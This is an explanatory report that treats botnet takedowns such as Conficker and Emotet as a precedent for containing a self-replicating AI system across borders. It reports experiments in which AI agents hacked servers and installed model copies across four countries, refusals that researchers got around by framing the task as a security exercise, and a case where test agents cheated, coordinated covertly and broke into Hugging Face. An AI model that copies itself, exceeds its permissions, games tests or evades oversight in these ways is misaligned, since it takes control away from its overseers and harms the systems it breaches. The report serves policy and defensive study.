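# Botnet takedowns as a precedent for containing an AI system that spreads across borders

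## What a botnet takedown is, and the argument about early disclosure

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls remotely. The operator can use it to send spam, steal banking passwords or install other criminals' software for a fee, usually without the computers' owners knowing. A takedown is a coordinated operation that cuts the operator off from the botnet by blocking the domain names it depends on, seizing its servers, or both. Takedowns are now fairly routine police work. In November 2026 Europol, the European Union's police agency, and nine countries dismantled three malware networks in one operation, as Otto (2026) reported in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*.

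Takedowns are also a possible precedent for containing an AI system that has copied itself onto computers in many countries. Governments would have much the same job of finding machines they don't own, in places where their police have no powers, and getting other people to switch them off.

Three of the largest takedowns make good test cases. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. It infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, and an informal coalition of companies and researchers worked to stop its author from controlling them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Avalanche Network Dismantled in International Cyber Operation*, Avalanche was a network of servers that carried more than two dozen kinds of malicious software and several money-laundering schemes from at least 2010 until police dismantled it in 2016. According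 to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), Emotet began in 2014 as software for stealing banking details and grew into a botnet whose operators sold other gangs access to infected computers, until police took over its servers in January 2021.

### How a botnet works

A botnet starts with infection. Conficker infected computers through a flaw in Windows, without the user having to do anything. Microsoft had published a fix weeks before the worm appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate by the security firm Qualys that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. Emotet relied on tricking users. Its operators emailed Word documents disguised as invoices or shipping notices, and installation began when a reader opened one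 and agreed to enable macros (small programs inside the document).

The infected machine then fetches instructions from a command server. The simplest way to connect the two is to write the server's numeric internet address into the malware, but anyone who analyzes the code can easily find the address and block it. Operators therefore moved to domain names. The domain name system, the internet's shared directory, translates a name like example.org into a numeric address. An operator who loses a server can rent another and point the same name at it.

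Defenders responded by taking away the domain names, and operators then adopted domain-generation algorithms, which produce a new list of names each day. The first version of Conficker produced 250 a day. Its author could run the same code to get the same list and register just one name. The infected machines worked through the list every three hours, so they would eventually reach it. To prevent this, defenders have to block every name on the list.

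But researchers who have reverse-engineered the algorithm can also compute next week's names, register them first, and point them at a sinkhole, a server that the defenders run. Infected machines that connect to the sinkhole get no orders, and they reveal their addresses, so the defenders can count them. The defenders could not order the Conficker worm to delete itself. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) explains that the worm rejected any new code without a valid cryptographic signature, and presumably only its author had the key.

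Some botnets have no central server. In Sality, active since 2003, infected machines passed commands to one another, and each kept a list of well-connected machines known as super peers. At the end of August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike injected false entries into those lists, and more than 15,000 machines lost contact with the network, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

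### Who controls which part

Nobody controls all of this. The infected computers belong to households, firms and public bodies. Most command servers are in the data centres of hosting firms, which rent out computers and may not know what customers do with them. Other servers belong to further victims. The servers that distributed Emotet were typically hacked web servers whose owners seemed unaware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

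Domain names involve more organisations. The buyer, called the registrant, gets a name from a retailer called a registrar. The registrar enters it in the database of a registry, which manages all names with a particular ending. For example, the American company Verisign runs .com, and CNNIC runs China's .cn. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit in California that coordinates the whole system.

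ICANN has less power than this position suggests. It accredits the registrars and registries for generic endings such as .com and .org, and since April 2024 its amended contracts have also required them to act against abuse. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* explains these amendments. But policies for country endings such as .cn and .ru fall under the authority of each country's own government, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

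The names generated in a single day can fall under all of these arrangements. CryptoLocker, a program criminals used to encrypt people's files for ransom, generated 1,000 possible names a day under seven endings. In their talk *Botnet Takedowns*, Addis and Garrick (2014), a security specialist and a senior British police investigator, went through a sample from 1 April 2014 and explained how defenders dealt with each ending.

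| Ending | Registry | Country | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com, .net | Verisign | United States | US court order |
| .biz | Neustar | United States | US court order |
| .org | Public Interest Registry | United States | US court order |
| .info | Afilias | United States | US court order |
| .co.uk | Nominet | United Kingdom | Nominet flagged the names for manual review |
| .ru | ccTLD.ru | Russia | The registry blocked registrations |

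An American court can shut down a .com domain wherever its buyer lives, and few other countries have that reach. Even so, two of the seven domain endings involved were outside American courts' jurisdiction.

### Why no state can do it alone

In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) applies the same principle to computers, saying that breaking into a machine abroad without the host country's permission can violate that country's sovereignty, even when the purpose is to stop a cyberattack. Canada, however, says that remote activity with negligible effects in a foreign country does not amount to enforcing Canadian law there. Its statement is available from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

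A state that cannot order a takedown abroad has to request it, which is slow. Piscitello (2012), in *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns*, warned police and lawyers that a registry or registrar may delay if it cannot verify a request from a foreign court or police force. He added that the conduct is sometimes legal in the country that hosts the name. During the Conficker response, some country registries would not block names without a court order. Piscitello noted that when malware produces a new list of domain names every day, even a one-day wait for a judge hampers the response.

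Hosting firms raise the same difficulty. When the FBI learned that the Emotet gang had compromised hundreds of addresses at hosting firms abroad, it notified the authorities in more than 50 countries and left it to them to act.

There is also no world authority to appeal to. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country-code domains, and ICANN replied that it had no authority to levy sanctions, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*.

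### The tasks of a takedown

The work comes down to five tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Find the machines. Researchers take the malware apart, work out how it gets its orders, and map the servers and infected computers by country.
2. Block the names. Registries and registrars stop the operator from registering or using them, or point them at a sinkhole.
3. Seize the servers. Police and hosting firms switch off the command servers or take them over, preferably all at once, so that the operator has no time to move.
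4. Clean up. Owners remove the hostile software, usually after a warning that has reached them through a national computer emergency team or their internet provider.
5. Keep watch. Defenders go on blocking new names and look out for new versions of the malware.

In practice, finding the infected machines, blocking the operator and cleaning up overlap. The best count of infected machines often comes from the sinkhole, so defenders can't finish finding them until they have begun blocking. Clean-up is easy to forget because cutting off the operator already stops most of the harm. But the software stays on the machines, and an operator who reconnects to it controls the botnet again.

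That is also why somebody has to keep monitoring a botnet after a takedown. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye registered the domain names that a spam botnet called Srizbi would use next. According to The Rendon Group, this kept the botnet's operators out for about two weeks, until the cost became too much for the company and the operators regained control. More recently, Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, reported that malware called Latrodectus resurfaced in the second half of 2025 after an earlier police operation against it.

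### What a spreading AI system would be

A spreading AI system would be an AI agent that installs working copies of itself on other computers without permission. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, lists autonomous replication among the warning signs of loss of control. The report uses that term for situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

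Each copy would need the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A model with a trillion weights fills a terabyte at one byte per weight, whereas a worm like Conficker is a small file. The copy would also need software to load the weights, compute the model's output, and let the model run commands and use the network. A large model needs specialised processors with enough memory to hold the weights, so an old office PC that could run Conficker would not be enough. An agent that leaves its weights in the developer's data centre and sends queries there is not a spreading system in this sense, because the developer can cut it off.

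### The argument for early disclosure

Suppose such a system gets out of a laboratory in a frontier state, meaning a state on whose territory developers build the most capable AI. That state is then the originating state, and the countries where copies run are host states. Its government has to decide whether to tell them, and when. Early disclosure means telling them before they find out for themselves and while their help can still limit the spread. Governments are not known for volunteering bad news about themselves, so the interesting thing about the argument is that it appeals only to self-interest:

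1. Copies of the system will run abroad.
2. The originating state cannot reach all of those copies without the host states.
3. The host states cannot help unless the originating state tells them something.
4. Delay makes containment harder.
5. So the originating state's own interest favours early disclosure.

Whether copies will run abroad depends on where the suitable hardware is, how well its owners guard it, and how good AI agents are at breaking in or paying for access. We can't determine these facts about AI systems and data centres by studying old botnets.

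The takedowns bear more directly on whether a state could reach every copy of an AI system alone. The useful evidence is a record of which steps police managed from home and which needed a foreign registry, hosting firm or police force. If a government had cleaned up machines abroad without asking, and without much protest, that would count against the premise that a state can't do this alone.

The messages partners sent each other during botnet takedowns can help show what host states would need to be told. In the Conficker response, ICANN staff sent each country registry a list of the domain names to block under its own top-level domain. A registry could act on that list without knowing how the worm worked or who wrote it. If partners in an AI case could act on equally little information, telling them something might mean disclosing much less than a confession would. Host states might not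 need to be told at all if they would discover the copies themselves.

Whether the premise about delay holds depends on how fast the system spreads. For most of 20 November 2008, about 3,000 computers infected with Conficker probed a monitoring system at the research institute SRI International each hour. By nine the next morning, the hourly figure was 115,000. A system that depends on scarce hardware might spread much more slowly. But Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A short delay could therefore be harmful even if the AI copies itself at a modest rate.

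The conclusion also depends on the assumption that disclosing early harms the originating state less than waiting does. A government that disclosed would be admitting that the problem came from its own territory. It could expect blame and claims for damages, and it might have to reveal secrets about the system. The Conficker, Avalanche and Emotet cases don't test this assumption, because the companies and governments that asked for help were fighting somebody else's malware and had nothing to confess. These cases can show how far foreign partners cooperate once asked. Evidence on whether a state will ask for help when it is the source has to come from governments whose own code spread abroad.

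## Finding out that an AI system is spreading, and where it runs

To contain a spreading AI system, defenders have to notice it, work out whose it is, and find the machines it runs on. The Conficker worm was easy to notice because SRI's monitoring system registered the jump in probes overnight, and the defenders didn't need to know who had written it.

An AI system could be harder to notice than a botnet, and its origin matters more, because a government can't disclose a problem that it doesn't know is its own. The most useful evidence is from 2026 and consists of two controlled experiments in which an AI copied itself and one real break-in in which the AI did not copy itself.

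### An AI that copied itself through four countries

RepliBench, from 2025, scored models on separate skills such as obtaining a computer or moving a set of weights, but did not test the whole sequence. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested it in May 2026 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an AI agent a single instruction to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act. They counted an attempt as a success when the new copy answered requests.

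Most runs took place between two sealed-off compartments on one server. To check that the result didn't depend on this arrangement, the team also set up machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. On the Canadian machine they started Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent broke into the American machine and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy in Finland then reached India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers then stopped the chain, although the copy in India was working and could have continued.

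Most attempts were less successful. The table covers attempts on the first target. The success rate excludes runs where the model refused to take part.

| Model | Open-weight? | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Yes | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Yes | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Yes | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Yes | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% |
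| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | No | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, March 2026) | No | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | No | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | No | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% |

Some models' success rates are lower when refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. But the refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often get around them by describing the task as a security exercise.

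The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how often it could break into a server and get Qwen, another developer's model, running on it. In this experiment, Claude and GPT installed Qwen rather than copies of themselves because they run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights. To spread itself, a closed model would first have to get its weights out of the developer's data centre, and then find hardware large enough to run them.

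Chains also broke easily. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Multiplying those rates gives an unbroken chain of three about once in a thousand tries, though a real copy could try again after failing.

The test was probably easier than a real attack would be. The researchers built the target websites and gave each one a single, easy flaw. The targets had no firewall or intrusion detection, and they stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. On the open internet, an agent would have to find a vulnerable machine with a suitable processor, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle to spreading in practice.

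The researchers had also told the agents to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-copying in its evaluations. Over the same period, from 2023 to 2025, models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the copying step works, but weak evidence about how many machines a system could take over or whether it would try.

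### A worm that chose its own targets

A team led from the University of Toronto built a worm that had less help than the Palisade agents (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The worm uses a language model to examine each machine it meets, choose a way in, and try a different approach if that fails. The team released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. By the end of a run, it had copied itself to an average of 20 machines.

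The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues explain on the project's website that it is slower than a traditional worm because each target takes hundreds of calls to the language model. They expect the gap in speed to shrink as hardware and models improve.

Microsoft's fix closed the Windows flaw that Conficker relied on. The Toronto worm worked out an attack for each machine, so patching any one flaw would have closed only one of its routes. It also read published security notices to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training ended.

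No AI company could have cut off the worm, because it ran an open-weight model on hijacked machines, each with a single graphics processor. It had no account that a commercial provider could suspend for hacking.

The design also makes it harder to say what counts as a copy. When the worm took over a machine with a graphics processor, it installed the model there. On weaker machines it installed only the software that carried out actions, which sent queries to the model on one of the hijacked graphics processors. Responders who searched only for machines capable of running a model would miss part of the infection.

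The researchers made the test network easy to cross by letting every machine reach every other, which they call a worst case, and by planting common weaknesses in the machines. They also gave the worm no means of hiding. To avoid helping criminals, they withheld the model's name and much of the design, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how much the result depends on the details.

Before publishing, the researchers told several Canadian government bodies what they had found and asked how to publish it responsibly. They invited other governments to contact them. This is a small example of researchers informing their own government and leaving others to ask, though nothing had escaped and nobody abroad needed to act.

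### Where an open-weight system could start

An open-weight model's weights are already public, so it doesn't have to get them out. In the Palisade experiment, the best of these models did as well as GPT-5.4, though far worse than Claude Opus 4.6. Air and colleagues expect open-weight models to keep improving at the task, because the closed models improved so quickly. Claude Opus went from 6% to 81% between the versions of May 2025 and February 2026.

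An open-weight system could start spreading from anywhere, and the state where developers trained the model might know no more about the outbreak than anyone else. This matters for the argument about disclosure, which assumes that the system comes out of a laboratory in a frontier state.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Parts of the test were apparently impossible, and many of the agents looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the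 attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July.

The models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout and did not copy themselves abroad, so this was not a spreading AI system. But they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, where they left a small program that fetched instructions from a public page. That resembles a botnet with OpenAI's test agents as the operator, and OpenAI could stop them by ending the test.

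The break-in partly answers the objection that the Palisade and Toronto researchers had planted the flaws in their targets, because Hugging Face's servers were production systems that nobody had weakened for a test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got in by combining login credentials they found on the internet with flaws they discovered themselves. But OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards for the test, an unreleased research model did most of the work, and the break-in didn't involve self-copying.

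The incident is still the best real evidence on how quickly people find out, because investigators later reconstructed who knew what. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI knew | What Hugging Face knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | |
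| 27 June | A security alarm led staff to the ExploitGym test; they let it continue | |
| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server, and rebuilt it | |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the break-in, which was under way | |
| By 16 July | | It had detected the break-in and removed the intruder; it announced that an AI agent system was responsible but didn't know which model |
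| 17 July | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alarm revealed an attack on OpenAI's own systems; staff began stopping the test | |
| 20 July | It found stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that its agents were probably the intruder | It told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack |
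| 21 July | It announced its role publicly | |

Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the break-in before OpenAI did and was the first to tell the public. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about it as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI got in touch again so that Hugging Face could cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's staff had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had stolen them. The companies then compared their findings and saw that the same OpenAI server name and outside storage account appeared in both investigations.

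OpenAI's staff had seen the alarms in June and early July, but they took the activity for a problem inside the company's own test systems. On 6 July they told the software's manufacturer about the flaw that the agents had used, and they restarted the tests the next day. A developer can therefore hold much of the evidence without realising that it has caused an incident elsewhere.

Finding everything that was running took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by 23 July. On 29 July its staff found and shut down another version that had been getting little use. OpenAI had full access to the computers it was searching, but a government looking for copies in other countries' data centres would have much less information.

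Hugging Face removed the intruder before OpenAI told it anything. That counts against the premise that host states can't help unless the originating state shares information with them. A competent victim may be able to defend its own machines without knowing where the attack came from. But Hugging Face could not have ended the tests at OpenAI, where agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems six days after the break-in.

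### Which governments heard, and when

American law enforcement heard about the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role, and at that stage did not know who was responsible. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement agencies. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people familiar with the investigation, who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had been notified of the attack.

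It is less clear when OpenAI itself told the US government. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Reuters gave no date for the briefing. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the incident to federal authorities. OpenAI's technical report doesn't name any government that the company told.

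Officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about incidents before these became public (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had just announced that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. The officials gave no dates, but OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July. If the officials were right, OpenAI gave the Commission about a day's warning at most.

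That is an early disclosure to a foreign authority, and it came from a company, not the US government. Companies that sell AI in Europe have their own reasons to keep the Commission informed, so even if a frontier state wanted to stay quiet, one of its firms might already have told the Commission.

The legal duty to report had gaps. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought it far from clear whether SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois applied. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging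 Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. An AI system could easily escape from a laboratory during such testing.

Another incident shows that a report can also come late. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI says, according to PYMNTS, that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and that the company is working with dozens of regulators around the world.

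### What a responder would look for

At the start, the developer is best placed to notice that a system is spreading. It can see its models' actions, read their written reasoning, and check which jobs should be running. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since introduced, which checks this reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The developer loses this access once a copy runs on somebody else's computer.

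The owner of the computer, or the hosting firm that rents it out, has to rely on cruder signs. Air and colleagues list several:

- Very large file transfers. The biggest model in their experiment took up about 119 gigabytes.
- Graphics processors working at unusual times or in unusual patterns.
- Newly installed software for running AI models.
- A machine that starts scanning the network around it.

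The Toronto worm left other traces. Infected machines contacted one another over unusual channels, new login keys appeared, and the worm tried the same credentials on many machines. Guan and colleagues warn that these traces come from the design of their prototype, and that an attacker could instruct a worm to avoid leaving them.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Companies that work with AI move huge model files and start new model servers every day. The Palisade agents also varied their methods, using several tools to copy the weights and, in some runs, downloading the model from Hugging Face as any customer might. A hosting firm would have to look for combinations of signs, such as a model appearing on a machine whose owner hadn't asked for one, just after a login from an unfamiliar address.

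There is also little time to detect the spread. Each copy in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant.

Hugging Face did much better than that by using AI. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. A national response team would want to have a model it can use for this work before an incident.

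Even if individual owners are good at detecting an AI system on their own machines, responders still need to combine those detections to learn everywhere it is running. Sinkholes could count Conficker infections because infected machines had to contact a domain name to get new instructions. A self-sufficient AI copy may not need to contact any outside server. Responders would then depend on many separate hosting firms and computer owners to check their machines and report back, which they are more likely to do if somebody has told them what to look for.

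### How attribution can fail

If investigators in Finland had come across the Palisade experiment without knowing what it was, they would have found a Chinese company's model on a Finnish machine that had been attacked from an address in the United States. In fact, an American research group had started the experiment on a machine in Canada. Investigators who suspected the Chinese company would have been wrong, and those who suspected someone in the United States would have been right only by accident.

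Investigators who find an open-weight model on a machine can identify the company that made it, but the model reveals almost nothing about who launched it. They may not even learn which AI did the hacking. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose and carried out an attack on a server, it broke in and installed a different company's model, Alibaba's Qwen.

A stolen closed model would be easier to attribute in principle, because its weights should match a file that only the developer has. Host states would need the developer's help to compare the two, but a digital fingerprint of the file might be enough, and it would reveal little about how the model works. This supports the premise that host states need some information from the originating state, at least to identify copies. The fingerprint would stop matching if the system compressed or retrained itself.

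Network addresses and account names can mislead too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used real users' exposed credentials and routed traffic through other companies' services, so someone who followed only those traces could have blamed the account holders.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had the credentials its agents had taken, and Hugging Face knew which ones it had lost. Once the companies compared these records, the link was clear within a day. They already did business with each other, and both wanted an answer. Two governments that distrust each other would have to share the same kind of logs, and the one whose laboratory was under suspicion would have a reason to delay.

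## Blocking the names a botnet uses: the Conficker Working Group

An operator can keep using infected machines after defenders find them. Conficker's defenders couldn't switch the machines off or make the worm delete itself, so they tried to stop its author from sending it new orders. To do that, they had to block every domain name the worm might contact each day. A few researchers began by buying names one at a time. Within months they were asking registries in more than 100 countries and territories for help.

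The Rendon Group wrote the fullest account. It interviewed 15 members of the coalition and let them review a draft, so the account largely reflects the members' own judgements of what succeeded.

### The lesson of Srizbi

In November 2008 internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company whose servers controlled the Srizbi spam botnet. Antivirus companies reported that spam temporarily fell by 60–75%, according to Piscitello. But machines that lost their servers fell back on a set of four generated domain names, which changed every 72 hours (Krebs 2009, *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*). When the security firm FireEye could no longer pay to hold these names, someone else registered them within a day and the spam resumed.

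The defenders had learned that they could keep an operator out of a botnet by registering its domain names first, but that one company could not pay for this indefinitely. Conficker appeared that same month and generated 250 domain names a day.

### Working out tomorrow's names

Conficker built its list of domain names from the date, as Leder and Werner describe in *Know Your Enemy* (2009). An infected machine contacted a large website, such as Google or Baidu, which defenders could not practically take offline, and read the date from the reply. It converted the date into a starting value for a random-number generator, which chose the length of each name, then its letters, then its ending. Machines with the same version of the worm used the same starting value, so they produced the same list.

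Once researchers had reverse-engineered this code, they could run it for any future day. A team at SRI also found a simpler method. They set the clocks on deliberately infected laboratory computers to a later date and saw which names the computers looked up.

The copy of Conficker's name-generating algorithm had to be exact. When Leder and Werner rebuilt it with different programming tools, a rounding difference after about the tenth digit made their version's results diverge from the original's within a few hundred operations. Anyone who relied on that version would have blocked the wrong names and left the names the worm generated available to buy.

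At first there was little coordination. The SRI team found that researchers and antivirus companies had already registered hundreds of Conficker names and were using them to count infections. One researcher told Krebs that he had registered several in the names of the FBI and Microsoft. Meanwhile, the FBI was investigating people who had recently registered such names.

### The fee waiver

By late January 2009 Conficker had two versions, A and B, each using 250 names a day, and the security firm Support Intelligence was registering all 500 at its own expense. Buying these names commercially would have cost thousands of dollars a day, according to a Microsoft case study reprinted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*. Other companies began to contribute, but the arrangement still depended heavily on Rick Wesson, Support Intelligence's chief executive.

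Having the registries block the names in their own databases was much cheaper. But ICANN's contracts with the registries for .com, .net and .org prohibited them from setting names aside on their own initiative, and registrations normally carried a fee. In late January, T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked for help from Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which ran .biz, and Joffe asked ICANN to waive the fee. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed and later waived the fees for all Conficker names.

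Most of the necessary people happened to be in Atlanta on 3 February for a conference on the security of the domain name system. Staff from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, three registry companies and several research groups decided that researchers would compute each day's list of names and send it to the registries, which would block them. ICANN's managers and lawyers agreed to consider a contractual exception that would let the registries continue until 1 April.

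On 12 February, Microsoft announced the coalition, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. By then the group held every domain name that Conficker would generate over the next ten days.

ICANN later turned the improvised waiver into a formal procedure. A registry for a generic ending can now ask for an exemption from its contract while it deals with a security threat or after it has acted.

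### What China agreed to

Version A used only domain names ending in .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Three companies managed all five endings, so the defenders could block version A without asking any foreign government for help. Version B, which appeared on 29 December 2008, added .cn, .ws and .cc. CNNIC, which runs .cn, has close ties to the Chinese government.

Members of the group worried about China and prepared their request carefully. The Chinese authorities answered soon after a public holiday and agreed to register the names in advance. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that China even took over names that already had owners, without first checking who owned them. That would have brought serious protest in most countries.

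However, China would not send the resulting data to the group's sinkhole. It ran its own, and attempts to exchange data between China and the United States caused conflict. A government may thus be willing to act on its own territory but not to report what it finds there. Responders to a spreading AI system would need governments to do both, because without reports from the host states they couldn't know whether they had found every copy.

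China's decision is good evidence that rivals can cooperate against a common threat. But the request was narrow and technical, and it came from researchers with help from ICANN staff, not from the US government asking China to help clean up an American mistake.

### A neutral place for the data

The group pointed the names it had registered at six sinkhole servers. The researchers used the servers' records to keep a running estimate of the worm's spread, and some internet providers used them to identify infected customers.

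A security company could use the data on infected networks to sell clean-up services to their owners, and a criminal could use it to choose victims. Members of the group also competed in business or for academic credit, and some didn't want a rival to hold the data.

In early February the group agreed to keep the data at Georgia Tech, a university in Atlanta, which diverted storage and network capacity from other projects. Companies signed access agreements, and some restricted how others could use their contributions. These terms persuaded many companies to share data, although several researchers thought the group then did too little with it.

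Blocking names also affected people who had nothing to do with Conficker, because the algorithm sometimes produced a name that somebody already owned. Version B was due to contact a domain belonging to Southwest Airlines on 13 March 2009, and the traffic from millions of infected computers could have slowed or disabled the company's website. Southwest redirected the domain to one of the group's sinkholes after the security firm Sophos published a warning. In a few cases the defenders shut down a legitimate site by mistake and had to restore it.

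### The author's replies

The author followed what the defenders were doing. On 16 February, four days after Microsoft's announcement, a modified version B appeared that could receive new code without contacting a domain name. Version C followed within weeks. (Microsoft calls it version D.)

From 1 April 2009, version C would generate 50,000 domain names a day. Accounts give the number of possible endings as either 110 or 116 because the worm chose from 116 suffixes under 110 top-level domains (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009, *Conficker C Analysis*). For example, it used both .bo and .com.bo, which are two suffixes under Bolivia's top-level domain.

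| Version | First seen | Names a day | Endings | Names each machine tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | All, every 3 hours |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | All, every 2 hours |
| C | Late February to early March 2009 | 50,000 | 110 | 500, once a day |

The choice of domain endings mattered as much as the number of names. Version C dropped the generic endings and used only country codes. The three companies that had blocked version A, and ICANN's power to waive its own contracts, were no longer enough, because the defenders now had to ask the country-code registries for help.

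### The names that the group missed

The author had to get version C onto machines that already had version B before C began to use its new list, and needed only one of version B's 250 daily names to do so.

He found one on 5 March. Porras and colleagues saw machines begin to upgrade at about 2 a.m. Greenwich time, soon after version B had switched to a new day's list. The working group then failed to register names it should have held on 10 and 17 March, and more machines upgraded. The Rendon Group put the number of missed names at two in one passage and three in another. The higher figure would fit if some members of the working group also counted the 5 March upgrade as a missed name.

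The causes were mostly human error, including mistakes in generating the lists. Many members were volunteers who had other jobs, did this work at night and at weekends, and had little time to check one another's work.

The number of machines that upgraded because of these slips is uncertain. From changes in infected machines' outgoing traffic, Porras and colleagues estimated that the first wave upgraded about 20% of Conficker machines and that the 17 March wave upgraded up to half of the remaining version B machines. The Rendon Group put the total at nearly a million computers. On 19 March one member told the others that they had lost the battle to stop the upgrade. However, millions of machines still had the older versions, and later analysis suggested that this assessment was too gloomy.

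### How much one gap would cost

The defenders' blocking had to be nearly perfect against versions A and B, because every machine tried every name on its list. If they missed one version B name, the author could potentially reach every online version B machine within a few hours.

Version C was more forgiving of a single slip, because each machine picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random. Suppose the author controls *k* of the day's names. Each try has a probability of 1 − *k*/50,000 of missing all of them, so the probability that a machine finds at least one in 500 tries is:

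1 − (1 − *k*/50,000)⁵⁰⁰

The percentages below are new calculations from this formula, not measurements of real machines.

| Names the author controls each day | Machines reached in one day | Machines reached in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 95% |
| 70 | 50% | Nearly all |
| 455 | 99% | Nearly all |

If the defenders had missed a single name, the botnet's author would have reached only 1% of the machines that day. Even if they had missed one every day for a month, the author would have reached about a quarter of them.

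A registry that refused to help would have been far more damaging. With the names spread evenly over 110 endings, each registry had about 455 a day. An author who registered all the names at one registry would have reached almost every machine in a day, and registering about 70 would have reached half. He could have chosen the country least likely to stop him.

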